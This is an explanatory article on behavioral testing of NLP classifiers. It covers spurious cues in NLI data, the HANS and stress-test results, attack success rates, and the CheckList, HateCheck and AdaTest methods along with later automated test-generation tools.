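# Behavioral testing, contrast sets and counterfactual evaluation of NLP models

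## Why accuracy on held-out data can mislead

Behavioral testing of a language model means changing the model's input in a controlled way and checking whether its answer changes as it should. A tester might change "a moving film" to "a tedious film" and expect the predicted sentiment to flip, or swap one actor's name for another's and expect it to stay the same. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) developed most of the standard methods between 2018 and 2020. These include CheckList, which tests one language skill at a time; contrast sets, in which experts write small variations on test examples; and counterfactually augmented data, for which paid online workers rewrite examples so that a different answer becomes correct. All of them respond to a weakness in the usual practice of grading models by counting right answers on a test set. By 2018, models were scoring very well on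 some of these test sets, partly by using shortcuts.

### How a text classifier gets its score

Most of the models in this literature are text classifiers: programs that take a text and output one label from a fixed list. To train one, researchers collect texts with the correct label attached and set some of them aside as a test set. On each remaining example the model gives every label a score, a loss function measures how far those scores are from the correct label, and an optimization procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the loss smaller. After many rounds the researchers run the model on the examples they set aside. Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on test examples drawn from the same source as the training data:

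held-out accuracy = (number of test examples with f(x) = y) ÷ (number of test examples)

Here f(x) is the label the model predicts for the text x, and y is the correct label.

Four tasks come up often. In sentiment analysis, the model decides whether a text expresses a positive or a negative opinion. For example, "Perfect performance by the actor" is positive. In natural language inference (NLI), the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and leaves open whether "Some puppies are running to catch a stick". In duplicate-question detection, the model decides whether two questions ask for the same information. "What's the difference between analog and digital system?"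 and "What's the main difference between digital and analog?" are duplicates. In reading comprehension, the model answers a question about a passage. If the passage is "The museum opened in 1911 and moved across the river in 1950", the answer to "When did the museum open?" is 1911.

Testing on held-out examples guards against memorization, since a model that had only stored its training examples would fail on new ones. It does not guard against spurious cues that are present throughout the data source. A spurious cue is an input feature that predicts the label in a dataset but does not determine the right answer. The loss function does not distinguish such cues from features that do determine the answer, so a model will tend to learn a cue if it lowers the training loss. Because the test examples contain the same cue, learning it raises held-out accuracy too.

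In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) counted words in a portion of the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), a large dataset whose premises are photo captions. "Sleeping" appears in the hypothesis 1,747 times, and 84% of those cases are labeled contradiction. Crowd workers had to write something false about a photo, and sleeping rules out nearly any activity. A classifier that answers "contradiction" whenever the word appears will therefore be right about five times in six, on both the training data and the test data. It will be wrong when the premise describes a toddler napping in a car seat and the hypothesis is "A child is sleeping", but SNLI contains few pairs like that.

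### Classifiers that get half the question

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) named this kind of cue an annotation artifact, meaning a spurious cue left in a dataset by the way people wrote or selected its examples. SNLI's workers received a premise and wrote three hypotheses for it, one per label. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. This should make the task impossible, because whether "There are animals outdoors" follows depends on the premise. The classifier, which used only words and two-word sequences, still reached 67.0% accuracy on SNLI, where always guessing the most common label gives 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a successor dataset with premises from genres including fiction, speech and government reports, it reached 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, against about 35%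 for guessing.

The give-away words reflect how people write hypotheses in a hurry. Entailed hypotheses are full of generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors", which workers used to generalize from a dog or a beach. Neutral hypotheses add a purpose or a detail that the caption leaves open. Contradictions contain "nobody", "no" and "cat", the last because so many of the photos show dogs. Some of these patterns probably come from SNLI's guidelines for workers, where the example about two dogs in a field already contains "animals", "outdoors" and the purpose clause "to catch a stick". Length is also a cue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens (words and punctuation marks) are neutral.

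In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same check on ten NLI datasets with a neural network. The hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six datasets and no better on the other four. The gap was widest on SNLI, at 69.0% against 34.3%. On another of the six, the model outscored the best published system, which used both sentences. The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets for which people had been asked to write the hypotheses, although Poliak and colleagues found no clear rule linking the method of construction to the size of the problem.

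These experiments show that the cue is in the data, but not whether a model that receives both sentences relies on it. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into an easy part, which their hypothesis-only classifier had answered correctly, and a hard part, which it had not. They then tested three of the strongest NLI models of the time. The best of them scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. On MultiNLI's first test set, the same model scored 87.6% on the easy part and 64.1% on the hard part. These gaps suggest that the models were using the artifacts, although pairs that defeat a simple classifier may also be difficult for other reasons.

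Removing the easy examples does not solve the problem either. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, which is a new artifact. The individual examples are fine, but their mix is skewed.

Language models now do some of the writing that crowd workers used to do, and they make the skew worse. Proebsting and Poliak gave SNLI's instructions, nearly word for word, to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They then built hypothesis-only classifiers by fine-tuning (further training) versions of BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, on the results. These classifiers reached 86% to 96% accuracy, compared with 72% on SNLI itself. In the GPT-4 data, the phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in 133,629 training pairs. A classifier trained only on the human-written hypotheses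 was more accurate on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on held-out human ones.

### Test sets built against a shortcut

Withholding the premise exposes only cues within the hypothesis, not those in the relation between the two sentences. To test for the latter, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, guessed what rules models might learn from MultiNLI and wrote examples on which those rules give the wrong answer.

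They suspected three heuristics, each a narrower version of the one before:

- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any hypothesis made of its words. "The doctors visited the lawyer" would then entail "The lawyer visited the doctors."
- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. "The senator near the lawyer danced" would entail "The lawyer danced."
- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" would entail "The actor slept."

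All three heuristics give the right answer for many ordinary sentences ("Angry tourists helped the lawyer" does entail "Tourists helped the lawyer"), so a model can easily learn them. For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where it succeeds and five where it fails, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template. The 30,000 pairs form HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). The dataset has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

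They trained four models on MultiNLI. Where the heuristics give the right answer, every model scored between 93% and 100%. Where the heuristics fail, the scores were these:

| Model | MultiNLI test set | HANS, lexical overlap fails | HANS, subsequence fails | HANS, constituent fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention (ignores word order) | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM (reads words in sequence) | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
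| SPINN (uses a parse tree) | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Scores this far below chance are more informative than scores near it, because a model that was merely confused by odd sentences would get around 50%. These models consistently gave the wrong answer that the heuristics predict. BERT got 39% on lexical-overlap pairs involving "and", but 0% on pairs that simply swap subject and object. Crowd workers found HANS harder than MultiNLI and got 76% correct, but unlike the models, they did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs (75% and 77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

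MultiNLI's own test set could hardly have revealed that a model relies on the lexical overlap heuristic. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs that support the heuristic and 261 that contradict it, in a training set of 392,702. If the test set has the same mix, about seven pairs in every 10,000 contradict the heuristic, and a model could get all seven wrong and lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Roughly half of the 261 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, so a model could get even those right by using a second shortcut based on negation.

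The finding still holds for models like BERT. In *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding shortcuts in text classifiers, BERT with ordinary training scored 84.6% on MultiNLI and 52.4% on HANS. It scored 9.5% on the pairs where lexical overlap misleads, with wide variation between training runs. Larger general-purpose models do much better. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the task as a plain instruction with no worked examples, and it scored 91% on MultiNLI and 82% on HANS. That is a gap of 9 points, compared with 32 for their own fine-tuned BERT. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do. HANS had also been public for five years by then, and some of it may have been in the training data.

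In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, published a year before HANS, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) started instead from a model's mistakes. They took the best sentence-encoding model on MultiNLI, sampled 100 of its errors on each of two evaluation sets, and sorted them by apparent cause. On the first set, misleading word overlap accounted for 29% of the errors and negation words for 13%. They then generated large test sets for the most common causes that they could reproduce automatically.

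Some of these sets test competence. One replaces a word with its antonym, pairing "I love the Cinderella story" with "I hate the Cinderella story". Another requires simple comparisons of numbers. Other sets add a distraction. Naik and colleagues appended "and true is true" or "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, or "and true is true" five times to every premise. These phrases are always true, so they add no information and the correct label doesn't change. The last set misspells one word of the hypothesis.

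The model that had scored 74.2% on the unedited data fell to 51.1% with the misspellings. It got 47.2% with "and true is true" after the hypothesis, 39.5% with "and false is not true", 21.2% on numbers and 15.1% on antonyms, the last two below the 33% expected from guessing. The other five models also lost accuracy on every test. The appended sentences are strange English, but human annotators still agreed with the intended label 91% of the time on the word-overlap set.

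The negation set tested whether the word "not" drives models towards "contradiction". Accuracy dropped sharply, but Naik and colleagues found no rise in false contradictions. The additional errors were false "neutral" answers, which suggests that the new words lowered accuracy mostly by making the two sentences look less alike. A fall in accuracy after an edit therefore shows that the edit affects the model, but identifying the cue responsible requires looking at the kind of error.

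### Minimal pairs

Comparing two inputs that differ in one respect is an old technique in linguistics. Phonologists call "bat" and "pat" a minimal pair because the words differ in a single sound, and the change in meaning shows that this difference matters in English. Syntacticians do the same with sentences, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". In 1972 the computer scientist Terry Winograd published a pair that tests understanding. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" refers to the councilmen, but if "feared" is replaced with "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. Hector Levesque proposed in 2011 to test machines with collections of such pairs, now known as Winograd schemas. A cue shared by both sentences cannot help, because the right answers differ. One of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues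 examined consists of pronoun puzzles of this sort, turned into NLI pairs. A hypothesis-only model scored 49.95% on it, the same as guessing, although they had expected the format to favor such a model because each hypothesis repeats the premise with the pronoun filled in. The pairing is a plausible reason, though with only 3,400 examples the model may also have had too little to learn from.

### Two kinds of edit, two kinds of error

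HANS consists of new sentences, but most later tests edit existing ones. How a model should respond to an edit depends on whether it is label-preserving, meaning the correct answer stays the same, or label-changing, meaning a different answer becomes correct.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested two edits to a pair of questions about analog and digital systems. A BERT model had correctly labeled the original questions duplicates, with 92% confidence. Changing "digital" to "digitized" in the first question made it clumsy but left the correct label unchanged, yet the model switched to "non-duplicate", again with 92% confidence. Changing "difference" to "sameness" meant that the two questions had different answers and were no longer duplicates, but the model still labeled them duplicates, with 98% confidence.

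The first mistake is oversensitivity: the prediction changes although the correct answer has not. The second is undersensitivity: the prediction stays the same although the correct answer has changed. (Chen and colleagues speak of fickleness and obstinacy.) In symbols, let x be a text that the model classifies correctly, x′ the edited text, and O the correct label as a careful human would give it:

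- oversensitivity: O(x′) = O(x), but f(x′) ≠ f(x)
- undersensitivity: O(x′) ≠ O(x), but f(x′) = f(x)

A word list cannot determine whether an edit preserves the label, because that depends on the sentence and the task. Replacing "race" with its synonym "competition" in "the whole race of human kind" destroys the meaning. Replacing "great" with its antonym "bad" in "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" still leaves a sentence that entails "we should have some outdoor activities".

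An adversarial attack on a text classifier starts with an example the model classifies correctly and searches for a small edit, usually one meant to preserve the label, that makes the model err. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), changing "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Spotless performance by the actor" switched a BERT classifier's prediction from positive to negative.

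The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified examples for which the attack finds an edit that makes the model err. Writing A(x) for the text the attack produces from x, the definition that Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, work with comes to this:

attack success rate = (number of examples with f(x) = y and f(A(x)) ≠ y) ÷ (number of examples with f(x) = y)

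*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) reports an attack that reduced the accuracy of a BERT model trained on film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. The attack therefore succeeded on 87% of the examples the model had originally classified correctly.

Some papers calculate attack success rate with a different denominator. The formula in *LimeAttack* (2023) divides by all examples, including those the model got wrong before the attack. Taken literally, this formula gives an attack that changes nothing a 40% success rate against a model that is 60% accurate. Success rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the denominators match.

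The same measure works for label-changing edits, where an attack succeeds if the model fails to change its answer. Chen and colleagues used it to measure both kinds of error in BERT, which they trained on MultiNLI while randomly swapping words for synonyms, a standard defense against synonym attacks. The success rate of synonym attacks fell from 37% to 11%, but that of antonym attacks rose from 57% to 63%. Held-out accuracy barely changed, from 84.0% to 83.8%, so it would not have revealed either shift.

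## CheckList: testing one capability at a time

Naik and colleagues designed their stress tests for one task and began with one model's mistakes. Two years later, in *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) turned this kind of testing into CheckList, a general procedure for language tasks, which they released with free software. The paper won the best overall paper award at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

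The idea comes from software engineering. Programmers write unit tests, each of which runs one small piece of a program on an input with a known correct output. They also use behavioral or "black-box" testing, which checks a program's outputs without looking at its code. Because a language model has no separate component for negation that could be run by itself, a tester writes sentences that are easy for anyone who understands negation and sees which ones the model gets wrong. This requires no access to the model's parameters or training data, so it also works on commercial services.

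### The matrix of capabilities and test types

A CheckList is a table that the tester fills with tests, with one row for each capability, or skill, that the task requires. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten capabilities as a starting point: vocabulary, taxonomy (synonyms, antonyms and categories), robustness to typos and irrelevant additions, named entities, fairness, the order of events in time, negation, coreference (whom "she" refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic.

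The tester has to work out what each capability means for the task. In sentiment analysis, vocabulary covers whether the model recognizes positive, negative and neutral words. In duplicate-question detection, it includes whether the model classifies "Is John a teacher?" and "Is John an accredited teacher?" as different questions.

The columns of the matrix are three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple labeled examples that checks one behavior, like a unit test. The other two types usually start from existing texts. An invariance test applies a label-preserving edit and checks that the prediction stays the same, while a directional expectation test applies an edit and checks that the prediction moves in a stated direction or to a stated label. Some cells can stay empty. In the example matrix for a sentiment service, the negation row has only a minimum functionality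 test.

These tests are deliberately easy. A model can often label a long film review correctly without processing a negation in the middle, because the review contains many other cues. A short sentence like "I didn't love the food" contains few cues besides the negation.

### From template to failure rate

A handful of such sentences could easily miss a problem, since a model might handle "didn't" but not "can't say I". CheckList therefore generates them from templates, which are sentences with slots. One template for negation is "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}". The tester supplies a list of words or phrases for each slot, for example:

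- **{NEGATION}:** didn't, can't say I
- **{POS_VERB}:** love, like
- **{THING}:** food, flight, service

The software then forms the Cartesian product of the lists, which means every possible combination of one entry from each. Here that gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I like the service". Lists of ten entries each would give 1,000. The tester writes the correct label only once, because every sentence from this template is negative. The result is a failure rate:

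failure rate = (number of test cases where the model's answer is not the expected one) ÷ (number of test cases)

A model that labeled three of the 12 sentences positive would have a failure rate of 25%. Ribeiro and colleagues generated cases from this template with longer lists, and Google's sentiment service failed 76.4% of them.

Thinking of words for the lists is slow, so CheckList's software suggests some using RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. RoBERTa is a masked language model, which means it is trained to predict hidden words from the words around them. If the tester types "I really {mask} the flight", its suggestions include "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". The tester sorts these into positive, negative and neutral lists and can reuse them in other templates. The software can also combine the suggestions with WordNet, a database of synonyms, antonyms and other word relations,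 and it includes ready-made lists of names, cities, nationalities and religions.

Sorting the words keeps the labels correct. If "regret" were in the list of positive verbs, the template would wrongly label "I didn't regret the flight" as negative and mislabel every other sentence containing "regret". Some templates, such as "This is a good {mask}", need no sorting because almost any noun that fits leaves the sentence positive.

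### Failures in sentiment analysis

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019 and got similar results the following April. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa after fine-tuning both on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, on which the models had accuracies of 92.7% and 94.8%. The test sentences were mostly about airlines. The table gives failure rates for some of the minimum functionality tests. Ribeiro and colleagues chose to publish tests with high failure rates, so these figures are not averages over all their tests.

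| Test | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly positive or negative words | "I despised that aircraft." | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Neutral words | "The company is Australian." | 0.0% | 7.6% | 4.8% | 94.6% | 81.8% |
| Opinion that changed over time | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
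| Negated negative word | "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| Negation at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| Negation far from the positive word | "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 74.0% | 30.2% |
| Author's opinion against other people's | "Some people hate you, but I think you are exceptional." | 45.4% | 62.4% | 68.0% | 38.8% | 30.0% |
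| Question answered with "no" | "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | 96.8% | 90.8% | 81.6% | 55.4% | 54.8% |

All three commercial services failed nearly every case where the negation came at the end or an aside separated the negation from the positive word. Either "positive" or "neutral" counted as correct when the negation came at the end, so strict grading does not explain those failures. The two research models did better than the services on almost every test that did not depend on a neutral answer, even though they were trained on film reviews and the services were sold for analyzing social media.

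The second row is unfair to BERT and RoBERTa, which had not learned a neutral label because SST-2 has only two labels, positive and negative. Ribeiro and colleagues counted their predictions as neutral when the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds. The high failure rates on neutral sentences therefore reflect the training labels more than a gap in vocabulary.

BERT's results on negation show that a model can score well on held-out data and still fail simple tests of the same capability. About 18% of the sentences in SST-2's validation set contain negation, and BERT classified 91.5% of those correctly, but it failed 84.8% of the simple template sentences with negation at the end. A plausible explanation is that real reviews containing "not" usually contain other words that point to the right label, whereas the only cues in the template sentences are a word like "awful"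 and a negation that cancels it. RoBERTa scored 93.9% on the natural negations, only 2.4 points more than BERT, but failed just 7.2% of the template sentences with negation at the end.

The 91.5% is still the better estimate of how often BERT gets negated film reviews right, because the tester chooses how often each construction appears in the templates. The 84.8% failure rate applies to one construction. How much it matters depends on how often people write that way, which CheckList does not measure.

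Ribeiro and colleagues tested fairness with the template "I am a {PROTECTED} {NOUN}", as in "I am a black woman". The commercial services labeled every sentence neutral. BERT always labeled sentences negative when the slot contained "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and positive when it contained "Asian" or "straight". BERT had no neutral label, so it would tend to lean positive or negative, but the direction should not have depended on the group. Ribeiro and colleagues add that passing such a simple test does not show that the commercial services are fair.

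### Duplicate questions and reading comprehension

For duplicate-question detection, the models were BERT and RoBERTa fine-tuned on Quora Question Pairs, a dataset from the question-and-answer site Quora. Both were about 91% accurate, which is better than people do on this benchmark. These are some of their failure rates in *Beyond Accuracy*:

| Pair of questions | Correct label | BERT | RoBERTa |
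|---|---|---|---|
| Is Mark Wright a photographer? / Is Mark Wright an accredited photographer? | not duplicates | 78.4% | 78.0% |
| Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm? / Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm? | not duplicates | 98.0% | 34.4% |
| How can I become a biased person? / How can I become a person who is not biased? | not duplicates | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| How can I become a positive person? / The same question with "a person who is not negative" | duplicates | 81.6% | 88.6% |
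| Is Nicole related to Heather? / Is Heather related to Nicole? | duplicates | 81.8% | 100.0% |
| Is Sean hurting Ethan? / Is Ethan hurting Sean? | not duplicates | 71.4% | 100.0% |

Every case in one of these tests has the same correct label, so a single failure rate is hard to interpret. A model that always answered "duplicates" would fail every case in some tests and pass every case in others, without having the capabilities they test. The results of tests with opposite labels therefore have to be interpreted together.

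RoBERTa passed every case of simple negation but failed 88.6% of the cases where a negation and an antonym cancel out. A rule such as "if only one question contains 'not', they are not duplicates" would produce roughly this pattern. A blanket preference for one label cannot explain the last two rows, where RoBERTa wrongly treated the order of the names as relevant for "related to" and irrelevant for "hurting".

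Ribeiro and colleagues tested a larger version of BERT on reading comprehension, using SQuAD's task, in which the answer is a stretch of words from the passage. The model scored 93.2 on SQuAD itself by F1, which measures the word overlap between the predicted and correct answers. But it failed 82.4% of the cases that required matching a property to its category. For instance, given a passage about a "tiny purple box" and a question about its size, it answered "purple". It failed 82.9% of the tests on "before" and "after", and 60.8% of those that asked who did something to whom. It failed every case in which the passage described a man and a woman and referred to them only as "he" and "she". It also failed every case in which the passage contained no negation but the question did, as in "Who is not an actor?"

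One template in this group revealed a bias that its authors could separate from the difficulty of negation. The passage reads "{P1} is not a {PROF}, {P2} is", and the question is "Who is a {PROF}?" A model that ignored the word "not" might pick the first person every time, whoever that was. Ribeiro and colleagues varied the profession and the sex of the two people:

| Profession | First person (not in the profession) | Second person (correct answer) | Failure rate |
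|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | man | woman | 89.1% |
| doctor | woman | man | 3.2% |
| secretary | man | woman | 4.0% |
| secretary | woman | man | 60.5% |

All four rows have the same sentence structure, so the negation cannot account for the difference. BERT tended to choose the man as the doctor and the woman as the secretary, even when the passage stated the opposite.

### Two trials with testers

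Ribeiro and colleagues invited the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service to a session of about five hours to find out whether CheckList is useful to people who already test their models carefully. The team already used public benchmarks and its own test collections for negation and emojis, and added examples to them whenever someone found a bug. In the session, the team came up with about 30 tests without having seen the researchers' own, and had time to implement about 20. Some covered cases the researchers had missed, such as sentiment inside hashtags ("#IHateYou") and implied negation ("I wish it was good").

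The team found many bugs it had not known about and said it would make CheckList part of its development process. But there was no comparison group, and the researchers helped write the tests in code. Five hours of concentrated testing by another method might also have found new bugs.

A second study did have a comparison group. Eighteen people with some training in NLP, eight from industry and ten from academia, spent two hours testing BERT on detecting duplicate questions. Six received no guidance, six received short descriptions of the capabilities, and six received both the descriptions and the template software. All wrote only minimum functionality tests. Afterwards they rated the seriousness of each failure they had found on a five-point scale, where 3 meant a bug worth investigating and fixing.

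| Average per participant | No guidance | Capabilities only | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs rated 3 or higher | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came from the list of capabilities. Adding templates multiplied the number of cases per test by about 40, but serious bugs rose only from 5.5 to 6.2, a difference that could easily be chance with six people per group. Participants without guidance tested robustness, vocabulary, taxonomy and, in a few tests, semantic roles, but none tested time or coreference. Participants rated their own bugs, but a person who had written none of the tests later rated the same bugs and got nearly identical totals.

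### Different authors, different failure rates

If a list of ten words can more than double the number of bugs people find, the results depend heavily on what the tester thinks of. A model may pass a whole test suite because nobody thought to test the sentences it gets wrong.

In *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation*, Bhatt, Jain and colleagues (2021) at Microsoft measured how much a model's failure rate depends on who writes the test templates. They tested an offensive-content detector that the company had built for its own use. Five annotators received the same written guidelines, and each independently wrote 18 to 25 templates. The detector failed 38.0%, 20.1%, 28.2%, 26.4% and 34.1% of the cases generated from the five annotators' respective templates. A failure rate therefore depends partly on who wrote the templates, and comparisons between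 models are safe only when the models are tested on the same set.

Writing templates was also slow. In an hour, annotators wrote five to seven, covering one or two capabilities, and a full set took them between half a working day and two days. They said it was hard to start from nothing and that they could not tell which templates were good without seeing the model's answers.

Bhatt and colleagues then retrained the detector five times, each time adding sentences from one author's templates to the training data. The failure rate on new sentences from the same templates fell to 4% or less. On the other authors' templates, it fell by 0.2 to 22.6 percentage points. So the detector had learned something general, but a developer who trained and tested it on sentences from the same suite would badly overestimate how well it generalized.

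Asking people who deal with the model's mistakes can widen the range of ideas. For *HateCheck*, which tests hate speech detection, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organizations that work on online hate. Most of the interviewees had been targets of it. Several complained that moderation systems remove posts that quote hateful remarks to condemn them, which led to two of the tests. From the interviews and earlier research, Röttger and colleagues drew up 59 candidate behaviors and kept 29. They dropped behaviors that depend on context outside the text, and those where people disagree about the right label, such as humor.

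Eighteen of the 29 tests contain hateful sentences, and the other eleven contain similar sentences that are not hateful, such as "I love immigrants" as a counterpart to "I hate immigrants". Röttger and colleagues checked their labels more strictly than CheckList did. Five trained annotators judged each of the 3,901 sentences, most of which came from templates. The team discarded the 22 sentences on which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with every other sentence from the same templates, leaving 3,728.

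HateCheck tested two BERT models, each fine-tuned on a different set of tweets, and two commercial services, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. Perspective was the best overall and correctly labeled 89.5% of the hateful sentences, but only 48.2% of the non-hateful ones. It got 3.8% right when a sentence negated a hateful statement ("No Muslim deserves to die") and 15.6% when a sentence quoted hate in order to denounce it. SiftNinja scored 96.2% on the negated statements, which on its own would suggest that it was the only system that handled negation. The paired tests showed that it scored well only because it called almost everything harmless, including 91% of the hateful sentences.

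Because HateCheck's templates differ only in the group they mention, results can also be compared across groups. One of the BERT models correctly labeled 34.9% of the sentences about women and 69% to 74% of those about each of the other six groups. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the tests to ten languages. It omits reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents.

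### AdaTest: a language model proposes, a person decides

Interviews add ideas once, before testing begins. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, use a language model to supply new ideas continually. People are slow at inventing test sentences but quick at judging whether a given sentence is a fair test, and for a language model it is the other way round. Their tool, AdaTest, repeats the following steps:

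1. The tester starts with a few tests on one topic, such as negated positive statements.
2. AdaTest puts about seven of them into a prompt for GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, which generates dozens of similar ones.
3. The software runs these through the model under test and ranks them by how badly the model fails.
4. The tester looks at the top few, accepts the valid ones and discards the rest.
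5. The accepted tests go into the next prompt, and those with the worst failures tend to go last, where they have the most influence on GPT-3's output.

One participant worked towards a failure in Microsoft's sentiment service by trying a series of negated sentences. The service gave "This is not good" a probability of 0 of being positive. It gave 0.28 to "I didn't think the pizza was any good", 0.6 to a later version about Thai escargot, and finally 0.94 to "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

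Ten people with a background in machine learning and NLP tested this service and GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that they used to complete sentences. They had eight minutes for each task, some with CheckList and some with AdaTest, and found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. A participant found fewer failures with AdaTest in only one case, and the difference was a single test.

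Ribeiro and Lundberg also had 24 people without technical training look for harmless political statements that Perspective would classify as toxic. The participants found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with a tool that only displayed the model's prediction as they typed. Who did the testing still mattered, because people were about half as likely to say they might post a statement written for their side by a political opponent as one written by someone on their own side.

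These sessions confirm that a passed CheckList test is weak evidence of a capability. In the 2020 tests, Microsoft's service failed on 4% of clearly positive sentences and 0% of negated positive ones. With AdaTest, participants found many failures on the same topics. The service labeled "I really liked this place" positive but "I really like this place" neutral. It had also passed the simple fairness template, yet it labeled "I am a racial minority" negative.

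AdaTest speeds up testing, but it shows the tester only the tests most likely to fail, so the share of failing tests in the resulting collection does not estimate how often the model fails. A template with fixed word lists at least gives a failure rate for a defined set of sentences.

AdaTest has a second loop for repairing the model. The tester fine-tunes the model on the tests it failed, then runs the testing loop again, because a repair often introduces a new shortcut. After fine-tuning on neutral statements about immigration ("I am an undocumented new hire"), a sentiment model labeled even "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral. The next round of testing found this error, and further fine-tuning corrected it.

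To evaluate repairs made with CheckList and AdaTest examples, Ribeiro and Lundberg used the tests from *Beyond Accuracy* and counted a topic as failed if the failure rate was above 20%. A larger RoBERTa model failed 22 of 53 topics on duplicate question detection. Each topic was repaired with either 50 CheckList examples or an average of 42 AdaTest examples, the latter written over about three rounds. Repairs with CheckList examples often made the model fail topics it had previously passed, while repairs with AdaTest examples almost never did.

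On PAWS, a harder dataset of sentence pairs from another source, the original model was 44.4% accurate. Fine-tuning on CheckList examples for six topics reduced this to 32.9%, while fine-tuning on AdaTest examples raised it to 53.8%. Accuracy on Quora's own validation data fell by less than a point in both cases. Fine-tuning on only the first round of AdaTest examples also tended to cause failures on other topics, so AdaTest's advantage seems to come largely from retesting after each repair.

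### Machine-written suites and their labels

AdaTest still needs a person to approve every test. Several later tools involve people even less, which makes it harder to know whether the expected answers are correct.

*SYNTHEVAL* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) leaves the final step to people. The 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 2 writes 100,000 unlabeled sentences. Llama 2 and the model under test then classify them, and the software selects the 10,000 on which their probabilities differ most. Because disagreement means only that one of the two models is probably wrong, people read the selected sentences, look for patterns and write labeled templates for those patterns, as in CheckList. The method would miss a weakness that both models share.

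This turned up failures that are hard to think of in advance. One sentiment model, a large RoBERTa fine-tuned on 15 datasets, was 92.4% accurate on SST-2 but only 10.2% accurate on sentences that call something awful and then add a correction such as "I was wrong". It also missed the sarcasm in "a perfect little atrocity" every time. Some of the labels are questionable, though. "I don't think this book is awful" is labeled positive because the task has only two labels, whereas CheckList accepted "neutral" for negated negatives.

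*AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) fully automates routine test writing. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus or Llama 3 writes the templates and word lists, and CheckList's software fills in the templates. Five existing classifiers then vote on each case to check its label. The software discards a case as too easy if all five agree with the intended label, and keeps it if three or four do. If two or fewer agree, another language model rewrites the case. The software then adds synonyms, typos, adversarial attacks and references to demographic groups, and the classifiers vote again.

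The resulting failure rates average 30.9% for sentiment and 34.6% for sentence similarity, about twice CheckList's rates on the same models. The comparison favors AutoTestForge because its filter removes the cases that models get right. Four of the eight models that Xing and colleagues tested were also voters.

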